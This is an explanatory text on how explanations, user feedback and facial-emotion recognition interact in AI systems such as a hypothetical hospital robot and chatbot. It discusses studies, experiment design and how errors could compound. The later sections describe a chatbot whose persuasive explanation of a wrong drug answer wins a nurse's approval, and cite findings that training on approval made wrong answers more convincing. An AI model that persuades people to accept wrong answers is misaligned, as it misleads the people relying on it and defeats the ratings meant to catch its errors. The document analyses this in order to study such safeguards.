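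In interviews, all ten players who had received explanations correctly named the emotions that triggered hints. Nine of the other ten had some mistaken ideas, such as that a thoughtful face would trigger one. The explanations therefore gave people a more accurate mental model of the system, but it is less clear that they improved the system's understanding of people. To measure understanding, the researchers used a second game in which the keyboard did not work and the dot moved only when the player made a face that would have triggered a hint. Players who had received explanations averaged 53.8 and the others 26.7. This score measures how well people can operate the recogniser, whatever they are feeling.

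This benefits a player who wants a hint, but someone who scowls to get one is using the recogniser as a control and no longer showing that she is angry. In a pilot study with 20 other people, the researchers found no significant difference in score or collisions between hints triggered by faces and hints from an ordinary button. If the hospital robot learned from facial expressions as implicit feedback, explaining this to the nurses would turn their expressions into deliberate feedback. The nurses would gain control over the robot, but it would lose the spontaneous reactions that its camera was there to detect. Researchers could find out how far this happens by asking players what they felt each time the system offered a hint.

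### What a face reveals about an explanation

There is less evidence that facial expressions can reveal when an explanation has failed. Guerdan and colleagues analysed recordings of 25 people playing a similar game with and without explanations of how the other agents moved. Earlier analysis of the game had found that explanations raised people's scores at the hardest level but lowered them at the easiest. The recordings could therefore show whether people's expressions differ between when an explanation helps and when it hinders.

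Nobody had labelled the players' emotions, so Guerdan and colleagues compared the outputs of different recognition programs and kept only the measures on which the programs agreed reasonably well. They had to drop sadness, fear, disgust and surprise. Surprise is the emotion that the hospital robot is meant to detect. At the hardest level, players raised their inner eyebrows less often when they had explanations. At the easiest level, explanations changed how often players' lips were parted. These were the only two significant results among 33 comparisons (11 measures at three levels), and we would expect one or two by chance alone.

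The signals were also ambiguous. Players who raised their inner eyebrows more with explanations tended both to feel that the other agents were in control and to report paying close attention to the explanations. A tutor would want to respond differently to those two situations. The programs' estimate of arousal rose both after collisions and just before players reached the goal. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that a system could use such signals to adapt explanations as people work. They analysed the recordings afterwards and did not change any explanations, so they could not test whether this would help.

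### Separating the effects of all three

None of these experiments combines explanations, feedback and emotion recognition, so they can't show whether the full combination works better than its parts. To find out, researchers could set up eight versions of the hospital robot, one for each combination of the three turned on or off, and randomly assign nurses to them.

The comparison would be fair only if the robot looked much the same to nurses with a feature off as with it on. A robot without emotion recognition could still offer extra explanations, at moments copied from another nurse's session. If nurses did as well with this robot, the benefit would come from the extra explanations rather than from reading faces. Similarly, every robot could have feedback buttons, but only half would learn from them.

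The researchers would need separate measures for the two kinds of expectation. For predictive expectations, nurses could forecast the robot's route in situations they had not seen. Some of the forecasts should come from nurses who had not trained the robot, to avoid the difficulty with CoExplain's editors. For normative expectations, other nurses could judge the robot's deliveries against standards the ward had agreed in advance.

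Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose each component improves forecasts by 0.3 standard deviations, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The number of nurses they need is roughly

N = (k × 2.8 / 0.3)²

where k is 2 for the effect of a single component, 4 for whether one component changes the effect of another by 0.3, and 8 for whether that change itself depends on the third by the same amount. This gives about 350, 1,400 and 5,600 nurses. The experiments on pairs of methods had between 20 and 43 participants, so they could have missed all but large effects.

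### How errors could compound

The methods could also make one another's mistakes worse, because all three depend on what the same person believes. Suppose the hospital chatbot gives a nurse a wrong answer about a drug and a persuasive explanation. She believes it and presses thumbs-up, so training makes similar explanations more likely. The system takes her calm face as a sign that she has understood, so it doesn't add a warning or offer to clarify.

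No experiment described so far follows this whole sequence, but there is evidence for parts of it. Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers. Wen and colleagues found that training on approval made wrong answers more convincing, although faults in their code weaken that result. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations made people much more confident but hardly more accurate. We can only guess whether such people also look calm. Marusich and colleagues found some evidence against the sequence, because extremely persuasive explanations did not make people rely on an AI more than neutral ones did.

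All three safeguards depend on the nurse noticing a mistake, because she won't mark down or frown at an answer she thinks is right. If she missed 40 per cent of wrong answers when reading the explanations, the same 40 per cent would get past her ratings and the reading of her face. If each safeguard missed 40 per cent independently, only 0.4³, or about 6 per cent, would get past all three. A persuasive explanation that raised the share she missed to 60 per cent would raise it to 60 per cent for the other two safeguards as well.

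Errors could compound even without persuasion. Suppose the builders have left but the robot's map still shows the corridor as closed. The nurse sees this on the screen and believes it. She approves of the four-minute detour, which raises its score from 6 to 16 if a thumbs-up is worth 10 points. When somebody corrects the map, the robot keeps taking the detour because the one-minute route scores only 9, as nobody has been able to approve it. Neither the nurse's rating nor her face could have revealed the mistake. The robot could have found it by trying the corridor once each morning, which would add one minute to the trip if the builders were still there and save three if they had gone.
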